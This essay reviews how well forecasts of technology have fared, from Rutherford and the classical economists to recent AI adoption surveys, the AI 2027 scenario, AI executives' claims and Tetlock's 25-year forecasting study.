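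Nuclear power spread much faster in France than in the United States. The French government committed to building reactors in 1974, and by 1990 they supplied about three-quarters of the country's electricity. The two countries used broadly similar reactors, so the difference was due more to policy, finance and construction than to what the technology could do.

Forecasters have also been far too cautious. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who looked for a source of power in transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". He had good reason, because the methods physicists then had for splitting nuclei used far more energy than they released. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, read a report of the speech and soon thought of a way round this. If a neutron could split a nucleus and release two more neutrons, the reaction would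 sustain itself. He did not know which element would do this, and his first candidates did not work. In 1938 chemists in Berlin found that uranium would split. In December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech, Szilard and Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first reactor.

Rutherford mistook the limits of the methods he knew for the limits of nature. But a list of eminent sceptics who turned out to be wrong leaves out the many who were right, such as the physicists who doubted claims of cold fusion in 1989.

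The classical economists lived through the early stages of sustained economic growth but did not foresee how far it would go. Thomas Malthus thought population growth would absorb most gains in output. David Ricardo, writing in 1817, expected the limited supply of good farmland to squeeze profits until growth stopped, and in 1848 John Stuart Mill still thought a "stationary state" lay ahead. British output per person has since risen more than tenfold.

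Crafts's figures help explain Ricardo's mistake. When Ricardo wrote, steam was adding about 0.02 percentage points a year to growth, and total factor productivity was rising slowly. Even with modern statistics, he could not have predicted the coming century from them. Small early effects are therefore not proof that a technology will never matter, though his case doesn't show that they usually become large.

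### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but to take decades. Better AI methods do little for the economy until someone turns them into products, people start using the products, and organisations and laws adjust. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each of these steps can happen only so fast, so a sudden advance in the methods would not suddenly change the economy.

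Safety is one limit on how quickly AI is adopted. A review of about 50 ways in which institutions use machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, found that most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. A sepsis-detection tool, whose inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, did well in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could not safely let them learn from unlimited mistakes on public roads. Adoption is also slow because much of what a firm knows is unwritten, so each industry, and sometimes each firm, has to learn by experiment how to use AI.

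In a later post on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that none of this depends on AI progress stalling, and that neither a disappointing new model nor an impressive one should change anyone's view. This makes the argument hard to test by watching the models. Their one forecast with a date is that the world in 2027 will look "pretty much like the world in 2025".

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, replies that AI spreads differently. A doctor can open a chatbot without the meetings, budget and contract that a hospital needs to install a sepsis tool. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The paper argues that the most aggressive adopters determine how fast AI spreads, and that the most important are the AI laboratories, which face little regulation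 and are good at using their own models. If the laboratories use AI to build much better AI, they could use that AI to overcome obstacles elsewhere.

Narayanan and Kapoor had partly anticipated this by distinguishing availability from use. In August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, whereas only 20% were using personal computers after three years. But a computer cost far more than a free chatbot, and most people used chatbots so little that generative AI accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

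oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects to the choice of reference class. A technology's effects may arrive gradually at first, the essay says, without this showing that the technology is continuous with earlier ones. The main reason to think AI might differ is that it could do some of the adapting itself. An electric motor could not design a single-storey factory, but an AI system can already write the software that connects it to a firm's records, and a better one might redesign the work.

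Part of electrification's forty-year delay came from working out how to design and run an electric factory, a kind of thinking that capable AI might speed up. Another part came from waiting for old buildings to wear out, which AI would not change much. Firms that mainly handle information have fewer such buildings, so they could adapt sooner than manufacturers or hospitals. They would still need managers willing to hand over decisions and someone to accept liability when those decisions go wrong.

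### How many firms use AI

Estimates of how many American businesses use AI depend on whom the surveyors ask and what they count as use. The Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of firms every two weeks, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* charts the results. A Census working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), also weights firms by their number of employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports a survey of individuals. The payments company Ramp counts how many of its customers pay for AI, and Inc. Russia reports Ramp's October figures. Goldman Sachs surveyed graduates of its training programme for small businesses, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

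| What the survey counted | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI in any business function | September–October 2026 | 24.6% |
| The same, weighted by employment | November 2025–January 2026 | 32% |
| Individuals using generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Ramp customers paying for AI | October 2026 | 56.8% |
| Goldman Sachs programme graduates using AI | August 2026 | 86% |

The Census figure is the best guide to AI use among firms in general. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports, from Ramp's data, that more than half of "all businesses" pay for AI, but Ramp's customers are not typical. Use also varies by industry. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that about 40% of information-sector firms used AI in the spring, compared with about 14% of retailers.

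Changes in the survey make the trend harder to follow. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about any business function. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) shows that about 12% of firms with at least 250 employees said yes in September 2025 and about 30% in February 2026. Someone who missed the change would think use had more than doubled in five months. In October 2026 the bureau changed the wording again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order. A forecast of the survey's results would need to state which version of the question it meant.

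Under the wording used from November 2025 to early October 2026, the share of all firms using AI rose from 17.3% to 24.6%. At that rate it would pass half around the end of 2029, seven years after ChatGPT's release. Electric motors took far longer to supply half of American factory power, but that is a much more demanding standard, since a firm counts as using AI if one employee asked a chatbot for help in the past fortnight.

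Firms have recently been good at predicting their own use of AI over short periods. TechInformed reports on a government study that found that in late 2025 just over 20% of businesses expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. In 2023, businesses expected the number of users to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14%.

Ramp's spending data support both sides of the argument about how quickly AI will spread through the economy. In October 2026, the median customer spent $16.32 per employee on AI, while the median among the top 1% spent about $10,200. That top 1% provided about 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earned from Ramp's customers. A small group has adopted AI as aggressively as the AI Futures Project would expect, while most firms have barely begun, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The average firm matters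 more for national productivity, but the heaviest users could matter more if they include companies using AI to improve AI.

### Productivity and jobs so far

In November 2026 the American commentator Richard Hanania wrote that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI had clearly been right, but that this "makes the lack of disruptive change even more puzzling". He asked where the growth and job losses were.

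The estimate of working hours that Narayanan and Kapoor cite helps to explain why the growth is hard to see. Assuming that AI made the hours in which people used it 25% more productive, the estimate implied that generative AI had raised American labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875% by August 2024. Even the top of that range is only about half a percentage point a year since ChatGPT's release. AI use has grown since August 2024, so the effect is probably larger now, but productivity growth often varies by a point or more between years for other reasons. Economists needed several years of data to be confident of the late 1990s acceleration, which was 0.9 points a year.

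Effects should appear first in software, since engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a purpose. In trials with nearly 5,000 developers at three companies, Zheyuan Cui and colleagues found that those given an AI assistant completed about 26% more tasks. But in 2025 Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring software teams, reported that although developers on teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more changes, the time spent reviewing each change rose by 91%. It found no clear improvement across whole companies. Both studies predate the current models, and Faros did not assign AI to teams at random, but the bottleneck in reviewing resembles the situation in early electric factories, where owners replaced the motor but changed little else.

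Evidence of job losses is similarly limited. Among the Goldman Sachs graduates who used AI, 84% said it had not changed the size of their workforce, 6% had cut jobs because of it and 5% had added them. Only 18% had fully integrated AI into their core operations. These are small businesses that chose to join a training programme, so their answers are weak evidence about large employers. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford have found weaker employment among young Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI, but AI's effect is hard to separate from the effects of higher interest rates and the technology industry's excessive hiring during the pandemic.

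Electricity also had no measurable effect on productivity four years after the first generating stations opened, which makes Hanania's puzzle less surprising. But a technology that would never transform the economy would also show small effects after four years. The figures so far give little reason to prefer either Narayanan and Kapoor's view or that of the AI Futures Project, which expects the decisive changes to begin inside a few laboratories. If productivity grew much faster than in the late 1990s for several years while most firms still worked much as before, that would be strong evidence against the idea that AI's economic effects depend on the same slow reorganisation as electricity's did.

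## Recent AI forecasts checked against events

AI's effects on the economy are still too small to provide much of a test, but forecasts about the technology itself are easier to check because the target dates of many made since 2020 have passed. Most people who forecast AI's test scores and revenue underestimated how quickly they would rise. The heads of AI companies predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred, and the car executives who promised driverless vehicles expected them much too soon.

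### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published a story called "What 2026 Looks Like". He guessed what would happen in AI in 2022, then guessed each later year up to 2026 by assuming his earlier guesses were right. Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, discusses the results with Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The table also draws on Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* and on an outside assessment, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025).

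| Claim made in 2021 | Date given | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' revenue is high enough to recoup training costs within a year or so | 2023 | Right: OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $2 billion, and training runs cost $100 million or more |
| The United States restricts chip exports to China | Mid-2024 | Happened in late 2022 |
| The largest training run takes about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations | 2024 | Close: one model trained that year took about 3 × 10²⁵ |
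| No substantially bigger models appear | 2024 | Disputed |
| The chip shortage eases as new factories open | 2024 | Wrong: the shortage got worse |
| Excitement fades and growth in chatbot use slows | 2024 | Wrong |
| AI beats people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation | 2025 | Happened in late 2022, against people who did not know they were playing an AI |
| Developers make models work longer on an answer, and in teams, instead of making them bigger | 2025 | Right |
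| AI propaganda surges, and the internet splits along ideological lines | 2024–26 | No such split, and less propaganda than he feared |
| A popular post on the forum LessWrong turns out to be mostly AI-written | 2025 | Neither Kokotajlo nor Collier knew of one |
| The age of the AI assistant arrives | 2026 | Right |
| Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots | 2026 | Too low: Kokotajlo says billions |

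The story is most accurate in its sequence of technical steps. Kokotajlo expected programs that predict text to become chatbots, then to write "notes to self" while working out an answer, and then to work in groups that check each other's output. Developers took all these steps, roughly when he said they would. He told Collier that he had simply asked what the obvious next step was with the technology of 2021, and that he had been lucky with the exact years.

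The outside evaluator split Kokotajlo's sections on 2022 to 2024 into 35 claims and graded them with the rubric that Arb had used for Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. Nineteen were fully right, nine were ambiguous or partly right, and seven were wrong. The share that was fully right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to five of ten for 2023 and seven of 16 for 2024. Overall, 54% of Kokotajlo's claims were fully right, compared with 35% of Asimov's. However, Asimov was forecasting 36 years ahead on average, and Kokotajlo less than four.

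The evaluator spent about an hour grading the claims and relied mostly on intuition. Some claims were vague, such as "the hype is building" for 2022. The evaluator also changed several grades after discussing them with Eli Lifland, a colleague of Kokotajlo's. Another judge would have reached a different total. The evaluator ranks the claim that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models among the most impressive in the story, but Collier counts it as a miss because companies did train some bigger models. Kokotajlo agreed with her.

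The forecast about chips was more clearly wrong. Seven new chip factories opened between 2022 and 2024, but only three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced kind. Collier suggested that people who expect fast progress in AI tend to underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo replied that he had made this mistake only about factories. He had not expected robots everywhere, and he had forecast that there would be no self-driving cars or AI-driven economic growth by 2026.

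Scorers chose this story partly because it had proved accurate. Nobody has collected the other stories that people wrote about AI in 2021, so the method is probably less accurate than this story's hit rate suggests.

### AI 2027 and the pace of progress

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI fully automates coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what happened. It expresses the result as a pace multiplier, where 1 means that events are moving as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast.

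In the scenario, a leading company was worth $500 billion by June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, six months after publication, so on this measure progress was about a third as fast as in the scenario. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace in February 2026 at about 65%. They averaged over categories of prediction, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the method. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered this a worse indicator. In July they raised their estimate to about 75% as more data came in. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites the group's August update, which gives 70 to 90%. The increase since February is no larger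 than the uncertainty about how to average the predictions.

The result for one of the largest components depends on which version of the forecast is scored. Progress on time horizons, the length of coding task that a model can complete, was 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the group's April 2025 model. But the graph published with *AI 2027* mistakenly showed a steeper curve, and progress was only 0.66 times as fast as that. A strict scorer would use the published curve because it is the one readers saw.

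Dividing by the multiplier also gives new dates for the scenario. Its decisive year, 2027, starts 21 months after April 2025 and ends 33 months after it. Dividing both figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, which moves the decisive period to between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, the period would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected later dates than this simple calculation gives, from mid-2028 to mid-2030, because they thought growth in computing power and staff would slow.

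This calculation assumes that the later parts of the scenario will slip by the same proportion as the early ones. The later parts depend on AI speeding up AI research, which Lifland and Kokotajlo found was behind schedule. They had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025, and their estimate for the end of that year was about the same as their original estimate for its start. The scenario's accuracy on revenue gives little reason to expect the research speed-up to arrive on time.

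Todd points out that the scenario described what the authors considered the most likely single course of events, which came earlier than their median. A pace below 1 therefore also does not mean that they were more optimistic than they admitted. In February 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a group that explains AI trends, asked 421 people to forecast AI progress that year. They were mostly junior AI professionals, and half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the results.

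| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 41% |
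| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters easily beat a baseline of "no change" on the five tests and on revenue, but did worse than it on public concern. Some of them had extra information about the tests, because OpenAI announced a new model called o3 while the survey was open, and it had already scored 24% on FrontierMath and 72% on SWE-bench Verified.

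The revenue forecast would have been too low even if the survey's starting figure had been up to date. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion from the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion, but it grew almost fivefold.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risks from its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Scored as one person's forecasts, these medians have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's forecasting skill, and OpenAI itself decided the outcomes.

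Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, scored her own forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. They had been somewhat too high for test scores and much too low for revenue. But in the blog's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she writes that by early March her January forecast for time horizons, a measure of capability, was already clearly too low. Other forecasters expected far too much. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a prediction that a model would reach 75% on a test called Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025, but the best score by then was 37%.

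Since the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In October 2026, Todd, a writer on AI who had joined the panel in August 2025, compared some of its forecasts with what had happened.

| LEAP question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
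| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competition programming, by end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above the average in all three groups | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Longest task that a model completes 80% of the time, by end of 2026 | Most panellists: 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help by end of 2025 | Most panellists: 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

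Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. An earlier tournament gives some reason to doubt that experts are generally more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. The tournament covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI, so experts could still be better on AI alone.

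Because Todd checked the forecasts before their deadline, forecasters seem to have underestimated progress more than they will once the deadline arrives. A record test score cannot fall, so by October a forecast for December can already have proved too low but not yet too high. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 was still open and may prove too high. But the timing of his check cannot explain the underestimate on FrontierMath, where he had not expected a score of 97% until 2030.

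Forecasters did worst on mathematical research. In an AI Impacts survey from December 2024, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem until about 2054. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, by the end of 2027. He reports that AI seems to have done so in September 2026, although mathematicians may need years to confirm the proof. If they confirm it, his forecast will have a Brier score of 0.86.

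Other panellists would score better on a similar question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. If that question resolved "yes", the forecast would get a respectable score of 0.16. The score is better partly because the question has a later deadline and accepts a lesser achievement. It would also be the same if the proof had come in 2039.

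### Amodei's 90% and other executives' claims

Amodei made the best-known missed forecast by an AI executive. On 10 March 2025, he told the Council on Foreign Relations that he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. In twelve months, he said, it might be writing "essentially all of the code".

He did not say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) and The Information (2025) both took him to mean all code everywhere, and a Fortune caption changed his "may" to "will". The more charitable reading is that he meant Anthropic's code. About seven months later, he said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. When his interviewer asked about all of Anthropic's code, however, he said it was true "on many teams".

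Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) concludes that the forecast failed even on the charitable reading. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, used public statements and private conversations to estimate that AI was writing about half of the lines Anthropic's staff added to shared code. Counting throwaway scripts would have brought the share closer to 90%, but few people would understand the claim that way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* later put the share at more than 80% in May 2026, 14 months after Amodei's forecast, which suggests the company was still short of 90%.

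*Claim Chowder* (2026), a post on the technology blog Daring Fireball published a year after the forecast, was more lenient. The blogger had expected to laugh at the forecast but thought that AI might well be generating 90% of all new lines of code by then. This was a guess, and even if correct, it would not show that the six-month forecast came true on time, because the rule that Fye's team used allows only about eight months. The twelve-month forecast can't be scored as wrong because it says only what "may" happen.

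Even if the forecast had been correct, it would have been a poor measure of programmers' productivity. Redwood guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive with AI writing 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. One reader objected that good companies review what they add to shared code, and expected productivity to rise at least fourfold.

Todd's rule of thumb is that what AI executives expect in six months takes six to 18 months. He calls their forecasts only a little too optimistic. That is fair for short forecasts, but if the error grows in proportion to the length of the forecast, something promised in ten years could take 30.

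Executives have done much worse with driverless cars. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists twenty predictions that industry executives made around 2017. Eighteen were for dates up to 2025, and Brooks, a roboticist, judges that none had come true even by the start of 2026. Newer promises have also slipped. In October 2025 the head of Tesla said its driverless taxi fleet in Austin would grow to 500 vehicles that year, but in November he said it would double, to about 60.

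### Brooks and Marcus

In 2018, Brooks mostly forecast that particular things would not happen before a given year. He rates his forecasts as fairly accurate but a little too optimistic.

| Forecast | Earliest date | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Electric cars make up 30% of US car sales | 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | The leading company, Waymo, served five in 2025 and planned ten for 2026 |
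| A driverless taxi service in a major US city that picks up and drops off anywhere in its area | 2032 | Waymo had something close in San Francisco by the start of 2025, with remote human help |
| A laboratory robot that can get around almost any home | 2026 | None by the start of the year |
| A robot that puts parcels inside the front door (laboratory demonstration) | 2025 | None |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 | Brooks counts large language models, which took off in 2023 |

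A forecast that something will happen "no earlier than" a given date is easy to get right, because it is correct even if the event never happens. Someone who predicted no change would have matched Brooks on most of the table. He did less well when he also gave a latest date. He expected more than one suborbital tourist flight a week by 2026, and no company came near that. His caution still deserves credit, since many people in 2018 thought him far too pessimistic and executives were promising the opposite.

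The exception is the San Francisco taxi service. It looks like what Brooks had ruled out before 2032, but he does not count it because staff can advise the cars remotely. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) relaxes the requirement that cars receive no remote advice for the forecast about 50 cities, where he would be right either way. If he had relaxed it for San Francisco too, he would have been wrong by about seven years.

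He also gives himself generous credit for language models. He admits he had no idea what the next big thing would be, and language models are a form of deep learning, so they do not obviously go beyond it. He may be too hard on himself about conversational agents. He expected agents with long-term context to be in use by 2025 and says they still lack adequate memory, but some judges would accept chatbots' current memory features.

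Brooks and Todd can both be right, because Brooks mainly forecast when machines would work reliably among people, while Todd compared forecasts of software and sales. Neither list covers everything important. Brooks, for example, made no forecast about SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times when he wrote and 582 times eight years later. He says this growth in flights surprised him.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, is harder to score. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, forecast rapid progress by AI in mathematics, and Marcus called this "pure fantasy". Todd counts Schmidt as one of the few people who predicted it, so Marcus was badly wrong on this question. But one remark is too little to judge his record by, and the title of his 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, makes a claim with no number or date to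 test. He has since made a forecast that others can score, betting Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, that AI will not be able to do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027.

### Why politics was harder

In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that people with good records on AI earned them by forecasting the technology and have done much worse on politics and culture. In "What 2026 Looks Like", the forecasts about chatbots, agents and computing power held up, while those about propaganda, censorship and a divided internet mostly failed. In *AI 2027*, China brings its AI laboratories and computing power together by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with each other.

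Nardo argues that forecasters could extend graphs of computing power and test scores, but had no graph of how Trump's views on AI will change or whether Washington and Beijing will negotiate. Albright gives a similar explanation for why computing was easier to forecast in 1967 than other fields. The AI Digest survey also fits this explanation, since its respondents predicted most test scores well but overestimated public concern.

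Kokotajlo's account of his failed forecast shows the difficulty of predicting how companies will use a technology, even when the forecast of what it can do is roughly right. In 2021 many technology companies seemed to be moderating political speech in a way that favoured the left. He expected them to do this more effectively with AI, and conservatives to build separate platforms in response. Instead, Elon Musk bought Twitter, companies lost interest in moderation, and several moved towards Trump.

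The division is less neat than Nardo's lists suggest. Nardo's mostly technical successes include the forecast that chatbots would talk about their feelings and that companies would shape what they said, which is at least as much about culture as technology. Kokotajlo also foresaw a political decision, the restrictions on chip exports, and got only the date wrong. Nardo's list of errors omits Kokotajlo's clearest industrial failure, his forecast about chip factories. Political failures can also be hard to establish. Kokotajlo thinks he was probably wrong about propaganda, but he is very uncertain because the people who run networks of fake accounts do not publish their results.

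Nardo also notes that *AI 2027* is less precise than the earlier story, even though a team spent months on it and looked only two years ahead. The AI Futures Project now gives broad ranges of dates, and its model does not predict the political response. This is sensible, but a political response, such as an agreement between laboratories to slow down, is one of the things that could most change the dates.

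### How far the record reaches

The many forecasts that proved too slow are not independent. Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly a test score can rise once it starts to move. Both mistakes affected his forecasts for mathematics as well as programming. Someone who guessed that the faster trend would continue would look skilled on a dozen questions because of that one guess.

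Many of the scorers were grading their own forecasts. They were not always lenient. Lifland and Kokotajlo chose the lower of their two averages, and Todd calls his forecast for the Millennium problems "woefully off". But they decided which predictions to count and how to interpret their wording, as Brooks did with driverless taxis.

Most of these forecasts looked ahead five years or less. Kokotajlo thinks the number of technological steps matters more than the number of years. His 2021 story went from text predictors to agents, whereas *AI 2027* adds large groups of agents, systems that keep learning, new designs and an intelligence explosion. He told Collier that his earlier success should raise her confidence in the later scenario, but only somewhat. She replied that at almost any time in history, people would have been right to predict that they would not live through an Industrial Revolution.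 He thought that economists who reasoned this way two hundred years ago would have missed everything that followed.

Accuracy in predicting test scores does not settle this disagreement. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 predicted the scores about as accurately as people who expected it later. Two forecasters can also agree about next year's scores but disagree by decades about what follows if only one of them thinks the tests measure most of what a researcher does. RE-Bench tasks, for example, have clear goals and quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once.

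## Tests of forecasting skill over years and decades

To find out whether people who forecast well over one year also do so over 25, researchers have to collect forecasts and wait. In these prospective studies, they fix the questions, the forecasters and the scoring rule before anyone knows the outcomes. Forecasters who do badly stay in the sample, and graders don't have to guess what a vague prediction meant, as the graders of Kurzweil and Asimov had to. Everyone answers the same questions, so researchers can compare specialists with other people and with simple baselines. But few researchers will wait decades for a result, so most of these studies cover months or a few years.

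### Experts and dart-throwing chimps

Tetlock began collecting forecasts from political experts in the 1980s and published the main results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts gave probabilities for political and economic events, mostly one, three or five years ahead. On questions within their own fields, they struggled to do better than specialists from other fields. They also had trouble beating base rates when forecasting changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators.

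The experts in the book did beat random guessing. They had trouble against base rates and highly educated outsiders, both of which are much harder to beat. Many readers nevertheless took the book to mean that experts are useless. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, writes that the specialists were "barely more predictive than dart-throwing chimps", with the chimps standing for random guessing.

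The book found that forecasts became less accurate as the horizon lengthened, at a rate that varied by region, period and subject. But it had no direct data on horizons beyond five years, so it is a second misreading to say it showed such forecasts to be futile.

### The 25-year study

Tetlock had also asked small groups of forecasters questions about the next 10 and 25 years, the last of which came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) report the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. They credit Muehlhauser, who had complained about the lack of good long-range evidence, with prodding them to write them up.

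Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Each group considered 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, and estimated the chance that each would declare itself a nuclear power and carry out a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a country would lose territory to secession or a border would move. Tetlock and his colleagues chose slow-moving subjects so that the forecasters would have a reasonable chance of being right, but left out easy cases such as Iceland, which nobody expects to build a bomb. Fifteen of the 47 participants counted as specialists in nuclear proliferation and nine of the 1997 group as specialists in borders, based on how they described their own work.

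| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons: no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
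| Borders: no change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

The base-rate forecasts had an unfair advantage because they used the actual frequency of change over the period, which nobody could have known in advance. Both the specialists and the other forecasters still beat them at 10 and 25 years. But on nuclear weapons at five years, predicting no change would have matched the specialists and beaten the other forecasters.

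The nuclear specialists did better than the other forecasters because they were better at distinguishing countries that would acquire nuclear weapons from those that would not. In 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that acquired them and 9% to those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% for the other forecasters, and they raised fewer false alarms. The border specialists did not have a similar advantage.

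The nuclear result is less long-range than it sounds. Only three countries on the list went nuclear: India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. The 1997 group was not asked about India, so the two groups' questions had five "yes" outcomes between them, and four of these came within ten years of the forecast. The fifth, North Korea's in the 1988 forecasts, was put to only 13 people, four of them specialists. Anyone who expected Pakistan to test a bomb soon after 1997 got credit for that one insight at 5, 10 and 25 years. The specialists' skill over the full 25 years was in judging which countries would still have no bomb, such as Taiwan and Saudi Arabia. On borders, four of the nine changes came after the tenth year, and the forecasters' error doubled between 10 and 25 years.

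This overlap also affects the statistics. The study reports a probability of less than one in a thousand that the nuclear specialists' lead arose by chance, but the calculation treats 126 combinations of country and horizon as if they were independent.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. The samples were small, the measure of expertise was crude, and the long-range questions were never a priority in the original project. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of ten percentage points and were told to round anything closer to zero than to 10% down to zero. Of all answers, 65% were zero. The rounding hardly affects Brier scores, but it hides the difference between a 4% risk and no risk, which matters a great deal if the event is a catastrophe.

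### How risk adds up

Anyone who forecasts over several horizons has to work out how a risk accumulates. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1% every year and the years are independent. The chance of a century without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%, so the chance of at least one is 63.4%. Some people mistakenly add the yearly risks, which gives 100%, or average them, which gives 1%. In general, if an event has probability f in each period and the periods are independent, the probability that it happens at least once in T periods is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ.

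The forecasters' answers were closer to this formula than to simple addition. But those who gave an event at least a 10% chance in the first five years mostly raised their later estimates too little. The nuclear specialists came closest to the formula. In the 1997 group, they gave nuclear war an average chance of 5% within ten years and 40% within a hundred, which is what 5% per decade compounds to. The others gave it 13% within ten years, which compounds to 75% over a century, but their average for the century was 42%. Averages across people follow the formula only roughly, but this gap is large.

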